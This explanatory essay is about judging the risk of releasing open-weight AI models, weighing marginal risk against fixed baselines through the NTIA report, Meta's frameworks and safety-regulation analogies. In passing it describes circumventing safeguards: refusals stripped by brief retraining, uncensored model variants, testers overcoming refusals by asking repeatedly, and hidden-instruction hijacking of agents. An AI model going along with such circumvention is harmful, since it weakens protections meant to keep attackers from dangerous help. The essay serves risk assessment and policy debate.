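# Judging the Risk of a New Open-Weight AI Model Against Models Already Released

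## What it means to compare a new model with those already available

An AI language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Many of the best-known models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and people use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Examples include Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen, the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss. People often call these models "open source", which is a little loose because most of their developers withhold the training data and training code.

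Publishing a model's weights has large benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most universities and small companies can only work with models that somebody else has trained. With the weights, they can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and they can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But people who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon can also adapt the model and run it on their own machines. A developer about to publish therefore has to judge how dangerous the release would be, and so does a government considering whether to restrict it. Both often do this by asking how much the new model would add to the harm people can already do with existing tools, which by now include many capable AI models.

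### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Nobody can recall published weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can deter many casual users by taking a model down. But anyone who kept a copy can still run it or post it again. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it.

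Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with harm, and only some of them are built into the weights. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Both methods affect the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets these safeguards too. Developers apply other safeguards on their own servers, such as filters that scan requests and answers, account monitoring, and bans on abusive users. These don't apply when someone runs the model on their own computer. Some developers publish a content filter alongside the weights, but users can trivially disable it, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an overview by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

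Some safeguards inside the weights last longer than others. Refusals are easy to remove, and UK AISI reports that even training methods designed to resist tampering fail after a few minutes of retraining on dozens of examples. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, because a model that never learned something has to learn it from scratch. In a joint study with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the institute found filtering more than ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards. But filtering is hard to do on web-sized datasets, where filters make mistakes and can remove useful material.

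Versions without refusals now follow most major releases. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 original models without refusals that people had posted on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Others repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, mostly into compressed formats that run on ordinary computers. Deleting the original does not remove these copies, because they sit under separate accounts and on separate sites. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in late 2025. For gpt-oss alone, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, mention hundreds of modified versions. A post by the company Engenious, which is not the strongest source, dates the release of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to 14 August 2026 and the first version without refusals to the next day. Michigan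 Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) points out that developers cannot see what people do with any of these copies.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk in a given situation, without comparison to any other. Marginal risk is a difference between two situations:

marginal risk = R(world with the new model) − R(baseline)

Here R is the risk of a particular harm, taking into account both its likelihood and its severity. The baseline is the situation the assessor compares the release with, and someone must specify it before the formula can be calculated.

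An invented example shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose 1,000 people with modest training try the same dangerous task, and let R be the number who succeed. R is 20 with internet search alone, 90 with last year's open-weight models, and 100 with today's strongest open-weight model. A developer now wants to publish a new model that is exactly as useful for the task as the strongest one.

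| Baseline | R(baseline) | R(world with the new model) | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search, no AI models | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Last year's open-weight models | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Today's strongest open-weight model | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The absolute risk after release is 100 in every row, but the same model correctly counts as adding a great deal of risk, a little or none, depending on the row.

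The zero in the last row depends on the assumption of substitution, which is that an attacker who could not get the new model would use the existing one and do just as well with it. Equal ability does not guarantee this, because the new model might cost less, or run on a laptop when the existing one needs a rack of servers. Models of similar ability can differ greatly in cost. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests in which the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 performed about equally on short hacking tasks. On the tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, at advertised prices.

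After measuring the difference between models, someone still has to decide whether it is large enough to matter, for example whether 10 extra successes in 1,000 are too few to affect the decision. The largest increase that a decision rule accepts as too small to matter is its tolerance. A rule may also include a risk limit, which is a level of absolute risk or dangerous capability above which the developer refuses release, whatever others have published. The increase alone cannot show whether a release exceeds this limit, because a rise of 10 successes could be from 20 to 30 or from 900 to 910.

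One reason to compare models is that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study of company policies. An evaluator can give two models the same test and subtract the scores. To estimate absolute risk, the evaluator must predict how many people will try to misuse the model, how far they will get and what will stop them.

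### The baselines in use

Developers and evaluators draw on at least five reference points.

- Human ability, either that of experts or that of ordinary people with internet search. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a comparison of this sort, in which the best models on a test of practical biology knowledge came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.
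- The technology of a fixed year, such as the models available in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, speaks of "static historical standards".
- The developer's own previous model.
- Closed models, which people can use but not download.
- The strongest open-weight model that anyone has published so far.

A fixed baseline does not change as developers release models; the usual example is the technology of 2023. An existing-model baseline includes the AI models already available. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call the two "pre-AI" and "post-AI", and found that developers do not consistently state which one they use. OpenAI did state its baseline for gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares the model with open and closed models that people could already use. Some companies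 also include clauses about competitors in their safety frameworks, the published policies that state which capabilities require which safeguards. GovAI reports that these clauses let a company relax its own measures if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones.

Closed models are an awkward baseline for an open release because their developers can filter, monitor and ban. A closed model may therefore help an attacker less than an open-weight model with the same test scores. However, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) warns against assuming that closed release is safe in itself, because people get around the safeguards of closed models too. How much the choice of baseline matters depends on the capability gap between closed and open models. UK AISI found that the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 trailed closed ones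 by four to seven months in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A developer who uses the best closed model as the baseline therefore assumes that attackers already have capabilities several months ahead of any model they can download.

### The six steps of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues

The idea of marginal risk entered the debate on open weights largely through "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", which 25 authors published in February 2024 while the US government was preparing a report on the same subject. The paper defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. Its method comes from threat modelling in computer security and considers one kind of misuse at a time.

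1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is. A lone hacker and a state agency have different means.
2. Establish the existing risk in the absence of open models. Phishing emails and disinformation are much older than AI.
3. Establish the existing defences, again in the absence of open models. These may be technical, like spam filters, or legal.
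4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given that existing risk and those defences. A model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a pathogen adds little, and a spam filter may catch a phishing email whether a person or a machine wrote it.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new, including with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete study need not be wrong, but it cannot show on its own that open models have raised the risk. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, since attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of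 real people made without consent, because open image models could imitate a specific person, some ran on a phone, and the harm had already happened.

The verdict on software vulnerabilities is out of date. When it was reached, the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. In UK AISI's 2026 tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed on its own about a third of a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network with no active defenders. The institute estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

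The method is also ambiguous about its baseline, which matters more now than it did in 2024. The second and third steps call for a world without open models, while the fourth uses the status quo, and the paper allows other baselines as well, even hypothetical ones. The paper considers open models as a class. A developer with one more model to publish would be adding it to a world that already has thousands, and for that decision a world without open models and the status quo are very different baselines. The paper also does not present the six steps as a rule for deciding on releases. They include no way to weigh risks against benefits, and they do not cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

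The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described a broad consensus that marginal risk was the right measure for open release, on the condition that companies or regulators first set a stable level of tolerable risk. Otherwise, small additions, each harmless compared with the last, could add up to an unacceptable risk. The chapter on open-weight models in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents marginal risk as only "one approach" and describes estimating it as complex and dependent on context. The chapter repeats the warning about accumulation and does not reject the comparison, but developers can no longer cite the report as evidence that experts agree on the method.

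### Why a weakly safeguarded model matters as a baseline

Because safeguards are so easy to remove, an attacker's options depend less on how a model behaves at release than on what someone can get out of it afterwards. Attackers need little or no effort to misuse a weakly safeguarded model, meaning one released with few safeguards or with safeguards that users can easily remove. GLM-5.2 is a recent example. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. It refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks set by the safety organisation SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused the hacking tasks that UK AISI gave it, but the testers overcame the refusals by asking again a few times.

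Once a capable open-weight model is public, it sets the baseline for later comparisons, and the developer of an equally capable model can argue that one more release changes nothing. Better refusals do little to change the risk a new release adds, because a determined attacker will remove them, but filtering the training data can change it. Two models with similar general scores may differ a good deal in what they know about pathogens, so the comparison has to be made separately for each kind of harm. It also requires a worst-case test, which evaluates the new model after its developer has removed its refusals and trained it for dangerous tasks. UK AISI calls this kind of testing a crucial step before an open release. If the older models do not get the same treatment, part of the measured difference will come from the extra training.

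Petropoulos and colleagues object that a comparison with existing models is tied to "a moving target". Suppose, in the invented example, that no release may add more than 10 successes to the strongest model already available. Eight releases that each add exactly 10 would all pass, but together they would raise the figure from 20 to 100, which is 80 above the internet search baseline. The dispute is over which baseline should decide whether a developer may publish, and what happens to the accepted level of risk if that baseline moves.

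## The case for using existing models as the baseline

Supporters of an existing-model baseline judge a release by what it changes. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding a new one doesn't reduce the help available to attackers, but it does prevent everyone else from using the new model. The US government adopted part of this reasoning in a July 2024 report, and Meta built it into its own release rules.

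### The counterfactual argument

The argument is counterfactual, meaning that it compares what happens if a developer publishes a model with what would happen otherwise.

1. A developer should judge a release by the difference it makes.
2. Anyone who would misuse the new model can download an existing one that is just as useful for the same purpose.
3. Withholding the new model therefore prevents no harm.
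4. Publishing it brings benefits that the existing models do not provide.
5. The developer should therefore publish.

The same reasoning fits in one line:

value of release = added benefit − marginal risk

Any added benefit is enough to justify release when the marginal risk is zero, as it is in the invented example if the baseline is today's strongest open-weight model.

Step 2 assumes substitution, which can fail even between equally capable models. Step 4 can also fail, because if two models are interchangeable, the second adds as little benefit as risk. The benefit has to come from some difference, such as a freer licence, better Swahili, or a size that lets a clinic run the model without an internet connection. Some of these differences also help attackers, who may also want a model that runs on a laptop. The argument is therefore strongest for a model that improves on its predecessors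 only at harmless tasks, such as one that is better at translation but no better at virology.

An existing-model baseline also gives a developer reason to withhold a model. If releasing the new model would raise the number of successes from 100 to 180, the increase of 80 counts against release. Developers then need to be cautious mainly about the first model that would make a dangerous ability publicly available, when withholding it can still make a difference.

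A common objection is that few people would accept "someone else would have done it anyway" as an excuse from a shopkeeper who sold a weapon to a customer with announced plans to use it. But a developer who publishes weights is not dealing with a known attacker, and most people who download them have legitimate uses. Supporters can also reply that a release rule is meant to reduce harm, and that a refusal to release that doesn't reduce harm only lets the developer avoid being involved in it.

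The right baseline also depends on who is deciding. One company cannot control what its rivals publish, so it has to include their models in the baseline. A government can restrict many future models at once, so it should ask how much risk they would add together, though it still has to include foreign models in the baseline.

### The NTIA report of July 2024

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public and report on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, received 332 comments and published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in 2024.

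The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. They must also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or be easy to modify so that they do. Such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating powerful cyberattacks.

NTIA defined marginal risks and benefits as the additional ones that widely available weights introduce, compared with closed models or with other technologies. A risk had to meet three conditions to count:

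- It is greater when the weights are public than when they are not. If closed models create the same risk, it does not count.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those whose weights are already public.

Since a risk has to meet all three conditions, the new model should be compared with the most dangerous alternative. Suppose that in the invented example 20 people succeed with internet search, 90 with existing open-weight models, and 95 with a closed model whose safeguards they have bypassed. If 100 would succeed with a new open-weight model, only the 5 beyond the closed model's 95 count as added risk.

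NTIA made these comparisons for two reasons. It wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits, and restrictions work best on models that are not yet public, because nobody can take back published weights. But the agency added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it "wise to distribute an unsafe open model". This is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the counterfactual argument. NTIA was asking whether open models as a class need their own rules, and it did not present the comparison as a reason to approve every new release.

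In practice the agency's baseline was mostly the internet, existing hacking tools and closed models. It said that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with biological or chemical weapons than information already on the internet. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear, noting that attackers could already get free tools such as Metasploit, a standard package for testing and breaking into computer systems. These judgements describe the models of 2024, and the best models have since scored close to experts on a test of practical biology.

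NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine whether restrictions were warranted, or whether they ever would be. It recommended a three-stage programme.

1. Collect evidence, by encouraging or if necessary requiring audits and disclosures, supporting research, and developing risk indicators and thresholds.
2. Evaluate it, for example by measuring how long open models take to match the abilities of leading closed ones.
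3. Act on it, by restricting access to models or by other means.

The agency foresaw some effects of a moving baseline. It expected open models to reach the abilities of closed ones "within months or years" and proposed using closed models as an early warning. It also recognized that most research examines models that are already public, so evidence of a serious risk might arrive only after the release that created it. But where it set the three conditions, it did not spell out that every release adds to the weights that are "already" public. A second model with the same dangerous ability would then count as adding no risk, even if releasing the first had been a mistake. The proposed thresholds could have limited this effect, but President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

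### Llama 3 and the comparison with internet search

Meta had more reason than most companies to care about NTIA's question. Its open-weight Llama family dates back to February 2023, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). In July 2024, the month of the NTIA report, Meta published the weights of its largest Llama model, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, describes two experiments on how much the Llama 3 models would help an attacker.

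In the weapons study, teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack, covering how to acquire the agent, produce it, turn it into a weapon and deliver it. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams used only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3, equipped with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and chance of success. Teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher, either overall or when Meta separated the results by model size and type of weapon.

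In the cyber study, 62 Meta employees, half experienced in offensive security, attempted a simulated attack using only the internet. They then attempted a different attack of similar difficulty using both the internet and the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta counted how many phases of each attack they completed and found no significant improvement for novices or experts. With 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Everyone worked without the model first, so any benefit from practice would have made the model look more helpful than it was.

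Both studies compared Llama 3 with internet search rather than other AI models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended that choice in an open letter the same month, arguing that the first question is whether a model enables more harm than information people can quickly find through Google. This comparison is more demanding than one with existing models. If a model adds nothing to what people can do with a search engine, it will hardly add anything for people who also have several other models. Meta therefore did not need to argue that Llama 3 was no worse than its competitors. A developer needs that argument only when its model gives attackers more help than a search engine does.

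### The "uniquely enable" test

Meta (2025) brought other AI models into the comparison with its Frontier AI Framework, the company's first safety framework, published in February of that year. It covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. For each catastrophic outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, which set out how a particular kind of attacker might use a model to bring it about. The model then falls into one of three categories:

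| Category | Effect of the model | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | It would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stops development |
| High | It gives significant help towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out | Does not release |
| Moderate | It gives no significant help | Releases |

A model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose that models A and B can each guide a small group with little training through making a known chemical weapon, which such a group could not do before. Another company has already published A, and Meta is about to decide whether to publish B.

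B does not uniquely enable the scenario, because the group could use A. B also doesn't seem to belong in the high category. Meta defines an uplift study, its experiment for measuring how much a model helps, as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". A group with B would do no better than a control group with A. The framework also covers only "net new" outcomes, which the same kind of attacker cannot currently bring about with existing tools at the same scale and cost. A has already made this outcome possible, so the outcome is not net new. B therefore falls in the moderate category, and Meta may release it. If B had been ready first, the same tests would have put it in the critical category.

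This result is correct under the counterfactual argument, since blocking B would achieve nothing once A is public. But it effectively lets the least cautious developer decide what everyone else may publish. Timing creates another problem when two companies are about to publish equally dangerous models. Each could reason that the scenario will occur without its own model because the other company will publish. Both would then go ahead, and neither model would have "uniquely" enabled anything. The framework refers to existing tools, which counts against this reasoning, because a rival's unpublished model is not yet an existing tool.

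At the time, the Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objected that the word "uniquely" narrowed the thresholds and that its meaning was unclear. Much would have depended on judgement, because Meta did not define significant uplift numerically and left the final assessment to senior managers. Meta could have held B back, but the definitions would not have required it to.

### Meta's 2026 framework and Muse Glimmer

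In April 2026 Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the 2025 document and moved away from this test. The main question became whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, that is, be a material factor in the outcome. Two models can both be material factors, so A's existence would no longer excuse B. Meta also redefined "net new" to cover outcomes that people could not bring about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". This baseline is fixed, so an outcome stays on the list even if A makes it possible.

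Other changes made the rules more permissive. Meta used to withhold models in the high category, but it may now deploy one if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. For an open-weight release, the company says it will consider attackers who can retrain the model, and will itself train the model in dangerous subjects, as in a worst-case test. Refusals alone are unlikely to be enough under those conditions. Meta also still uses existing models for comparison in places. It tests similar models from other developers alongside its own, control groups in its uplift studies have access to existing AI models, and "uniquely enable" remains one of the ways a model can qualify for the critical category.

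Meta returned to open releases in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from its closed model Muse Spark. A compressed version fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a well-equipped home computer may have. According to Meta's documentation, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model falls outside the framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated it moderate or lower in every area. For cyberattacks and loss of control, it inferred the rating from the stronger Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same one.

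For chemical and biological risks Meta ran new tests, with Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and the larger Chinese model Kimi K3 for comparison. Four of the six results, as percentages, were:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 (31B) | Qwen3.6 (27B) | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, on solving problems in virology experiments | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| WMDP, biology questions related to weapons | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
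| WMDP, chemistry questions related to weapons | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
| ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was roughly level with models of its size and weaker than larger open-weight ones, and so "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". This is the counterfactual argument, with existing models as the baseline. One of those models, Kimi K3, had come out only on 16 July. Meta also tested Muse Glimmer against the particular obstacles that hold back real attackers, and again rated it moderate or lower.

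The scores support the conclusion fairly well, though some comparisons support it less than others. Muse Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on all six tests, but the gap on ProtocolQA was only 1.7 points. For an attacker with only a home computer, the relevant comparison is with the smaller models, and Muse Glimmer outscored them all on two tests, the WMDP biology questions and ProtocolQA. Such small differences may mean little in practice, but they show that a model can be no more capable than existing models overall and still be better at one skill.

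By October Meta had another framework, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and a much larger open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model met the framework's thresholds for release and had extra safety training because its weights would be public. Meta could have argued from existing models here too, since *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) placed Muse Spark Open well ahead of other American open models but behind the best Chinese ones. The announcement instead based its safety case on Meta's own thresholds. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Meta also has a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary.

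### Whether safer models draw users away from weaker ones

The counterfactual argument shows at most that a release does no additional harm. Some supporters of open models also argue that a release can make the world safer. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" in *The Future is for Everyone* and rejects the idea that safety requires concentrating AI in a few institutions. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him as saying that restricting the current open-source ecosystem would be a mistake. Test scores cannot settle this argument, which is about political power as much as misuse.

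Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, that some of them are more dangerous than they need to be, and that they would spread further if American developers stopped releasing open-weight models. Closed American models could not replace them, because open models are often cheaper and users can adapt and run them themselves. Hedlin wants the United States to develop open models with dangerous abilities removed and with safeguards that users cannot easily strip out. It could spread its methods for doing this through its own releases and share them with China, much as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. To pay for this, Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set performance and safety standards.

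Whether such a release lowers total harm depends on who uses the new model. Some users will switch from a weaker model, and others will be newcomers who used no such model before:

change in harm = (newcomers × harm per user of the new model) − (switchers × reduction in harm per user)

One of Meta's own tests of Muse Glimmer measures how often an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. The attacks succeeded 40.3% of the time against Qwen3.6, 28.4% against Muse Glimmer and 25.6% against Gemma 4. If people who switched from Qwen3.6 to Muse Glimmer faced 1,000 such attacks, about 119 fewer would succeed than if they hadn't switched. But if new users who hadn't switched from another model faced about 420 attacks, roughly 119 would succeed, cancelling that reduction. People who switched from Gemma 4 would be slightly worse off.

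There is little direct evidence that users switch models for safety reasons. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western ones before the releases of October 2026, and describes the American models of that period as "largely irrelevant" to people who needed top performance. This suggests that such users choose mainly on capability, so a safer model must be nearly as capable as its rivals to displace them. The compressed version of Muse Glimmer had 136,783 downloads in one month, but download counts do not show which model people used before or whether they stopped using it. A study that tracked the same users before and after a safer model's release would provide better evidence.

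Even if many users did switch, they would mostly be people who leave the safeguards in place, such as companies, researchers and hobbyists. They could still benefit, because hijacked agents and leaked data harm people who never meant to misuse anything. An attacker has no reason to prefer the safer model unless it is also more capable, and then its safeguards help only if the attacker can't remove them. If attackers can remove them in minutes, a model good enough to win users from its rivals would also give attackers another capable model to choose from.

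## The case for a fixed baseline or a limit on total risk

Even if the counterfactual argument is right about every release, people can end up facing a risk they would never have agreed to. In the invented example, 100 people in 1,000 already succeed, and releasing another model as strong as today's strongest does not raise that number. Comparing one model with another does not show whether 100 is acceptable.

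### Why the total matters

The opposing argument has five steps.

1. The people whom a technology might harm bear its total risk, and not just the latest addition.
2. A product is safe enough only if the total risk with it in use is acceptable.
3. A comparison with another risky product can show this only if the other product is itself acceptably safe.
4. Nobody has shown that the most dangerous open-weight models now available are acceptably safe.
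5. A comparison with them therefore cannot show that a new release is.

Someone who favours an existing-model baseline can accept all five steps and still publish the model, arguing that withholding it would not lower the total risk. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since supporters of a fixed baseline or a limit on total risk ask whether the situation is acceptable, while supporters of an existing-model baseline ask whether withholding this model would improve it.

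Older industries set limits on absolute risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples, neither of which changes when a competitor builds a riskier aircraft or reactor. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

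Even these limits don't cap the total harm to society. At one failure per billion flight hours, 100 million hours of flying would produce 0.1 expected failures, and doubling the hours would double that number. The limit restricts the risk to each passenger, however many others fly. Open-weight models have no obvious equivalent of the flight hour, since nobody knows how many copies are running or what people do with them.

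A fixed baseline is closely related to a limit. If R₀ is the risk in the baseline situation and T is the tolerance, then

R(world with the new model) − R₀ ≤ T

is the same rule as

R(world with the new model) ≤ R₀ + T.

The rule caps total risk as long as the baseline R₀ and the tolerance T stay fixed. With internet search as the baseline (20 successes in the invented example) and a tolerance of 30, the cap is 50 successes, which last year's models had already exceeded. If the baseline is existing models instead, R₀ rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous model, and the cap rises with it.

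For a danger that would not exist without AI, R₀ is zero and the increase equals the total. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes such dangers, for example an AI system escaping human control, from those that AI only makes worse, such as cyberattacks. For the latter, it usually prefers thresholds based on the increase, provided the increase is stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

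### What Alaga and Chen found

Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes a fixed pre-AI baseline and a post-AI baseline that includes "the most risk-enabling models already available". The post-AI baseline makes the comparison as favourable to the new model as possible, because the developer only has to match the most dangerous model on the market rather than a typical one.

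The safety policies that Alaga and Chen reviewed do not consistently specify a baseline, so the claim "This model does not significantly increase risk" can mean very different things. It is a strong claim if it means that the model adds nothing to internet search, as Meta found for Llama 3, but much weaker if it means only that the model matches several others. In the invented example, the gap between the two claims is 80 successes. Alaga and Chen warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could let each model look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

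They make three recommendations to developers:

1. Say whether the baseline is pre-AI or post-AI.
2. Be more open about the factors that affect risk.
3. Prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

The first takes almost no effort, although "pre-AI" needs a more exact definition than a year. The first Llama models came out in 2023, so that year's technology already included open-weight models. The third is much harder to carry out when the risk comes from published weights, because developers cannot withdraw them. Most of the reduction would have to come from other measures, such as companies screening orders for synthetic DNA. None of the three requires developers to give up post-AI baselines.

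### The second careless laboratory

Critics of the comparison often draw analogies to other dangerous activities. In a 2026 essay objecting to marginal risk as an accepted standard, AI researcher David Scott Krueger imagines a laboratory that experiments on dangerous viruses, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. The people who run it learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger thinks it is obvious that this does not make their conduct acceptable.

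He is right, but calculating the marginal risk gives the same answer. If accidents at the two laboratories are independent, one laboratory has an 11.4% chance of causing a pandemic within a year, and the two together have a 21.4% chance of causing at least one. The second laboratory adds 10 percentage points, nearly as much as the first. The example therefore refutes only people who assume, without calculating it, that their contribution must be small because others are reckless too.

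The laboratory analogy holds for harms that each model can cause separately. GovAI gives the example of bad health advice, which is likely to harm more people as more people use careless models. It also suggests that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, two such models could double the probability. The analogy is weaker for deliberate misuse, because a second laboratory adds another place from which a virus can leak, but an attacker who already has one capable model may gain nothing from another just like it.

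Krueger also argues that, because only about three to ten companies develop the most advanced AI, one company's share of the risk might be a third or a tenth of the total. If the total is a serious chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is still far too much. He concedes that this calculation overstates each company's share, because two disasters that would each kill everyone are no worse than one.

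That concession shows that marginal risk can shrink as total risk grows. Suppose each laboratory had an 80% chance of causing a pandemic within the year. Two of them would make a pandemic 96% likely, and a third would raise this to 99.2%. The third laboratory would add only 3.2 points, less than a third of what the second added in Krueger's milder case, because a pandemic would already be almost certain. A small marginal risk may therefore mean either that a product is harmless or that the situation is already so bad that one more product adds little risk.

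Virus research also gives some support to judging a new model against those already released. GovAI notes that when several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk of one more laboratory fairly low, while work on a new pathogen is more likely to seem unacceptable. But unlike AI developers, these laboratories operate under strict regulatory oversight.

### Airlines and railways

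GovAI finds it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. The competitor's crashes don't make this company's passengers any safer, so lower standards would kill more people. As with the laboratories, a correct calculation of marginal risk already rules this out. The example is more useful for showing who has the authority to set limits. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the airlines, decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen. It can also ground an unsafe aircraft, whereas no regulator can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

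Railways are a harder case for the critics, because European rail regulation does compare new systems with existing ones. The principle, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, means that a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art. France has a version for trams, metros and similar systems, which STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) explains. STRMTG, the state's technical service for such transport, attaches several conditions to the comparison:

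- The reference system must have a good record in operation, and state inspectors must accept it as a reference.
- The new system has to take account of improvements in engineering practice, so matching an old tram may not be enough.
- Designers may not offset a greater risk of collective accidents, such as derailments, with a lower risk of accidents to individuals.
- Designers may not count the safety gained when travellers switch from roads to the new line. STRMTG believes that counting it would inevitably drag down the safety of future systems.

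British rail rules are similar. The regulator, ORR, says a reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, so that it would "still qualify for approval" today, and must operate under similar conditions. An independent body must assess the work. Comparison is one of three accepted methods, alongside following recognised codes of practice and estimating the risk directly. When engineers estimate the risk numerically for an electronic system whose failure could directly cause a catastrophe, they can stop reducing the risk once they have shown that the failure occurs at most once per billion operating hours.

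If AI developers followed these rules, a public model could serve as a baseline only after someone had shown that it was acceptably safe. GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's dangerous tasks, would have trouble meeting that requirement. The French rule on road traffic is also relevant to the claim that safer open-weight models do good by drawing users away from less safe ones. Under that rule, designers cannot justify a tram that is more dangerous than other trams by showing that it is safer than driving, even though it might well save lives. France gives up some possible benefit to keep its safety standard from falling.

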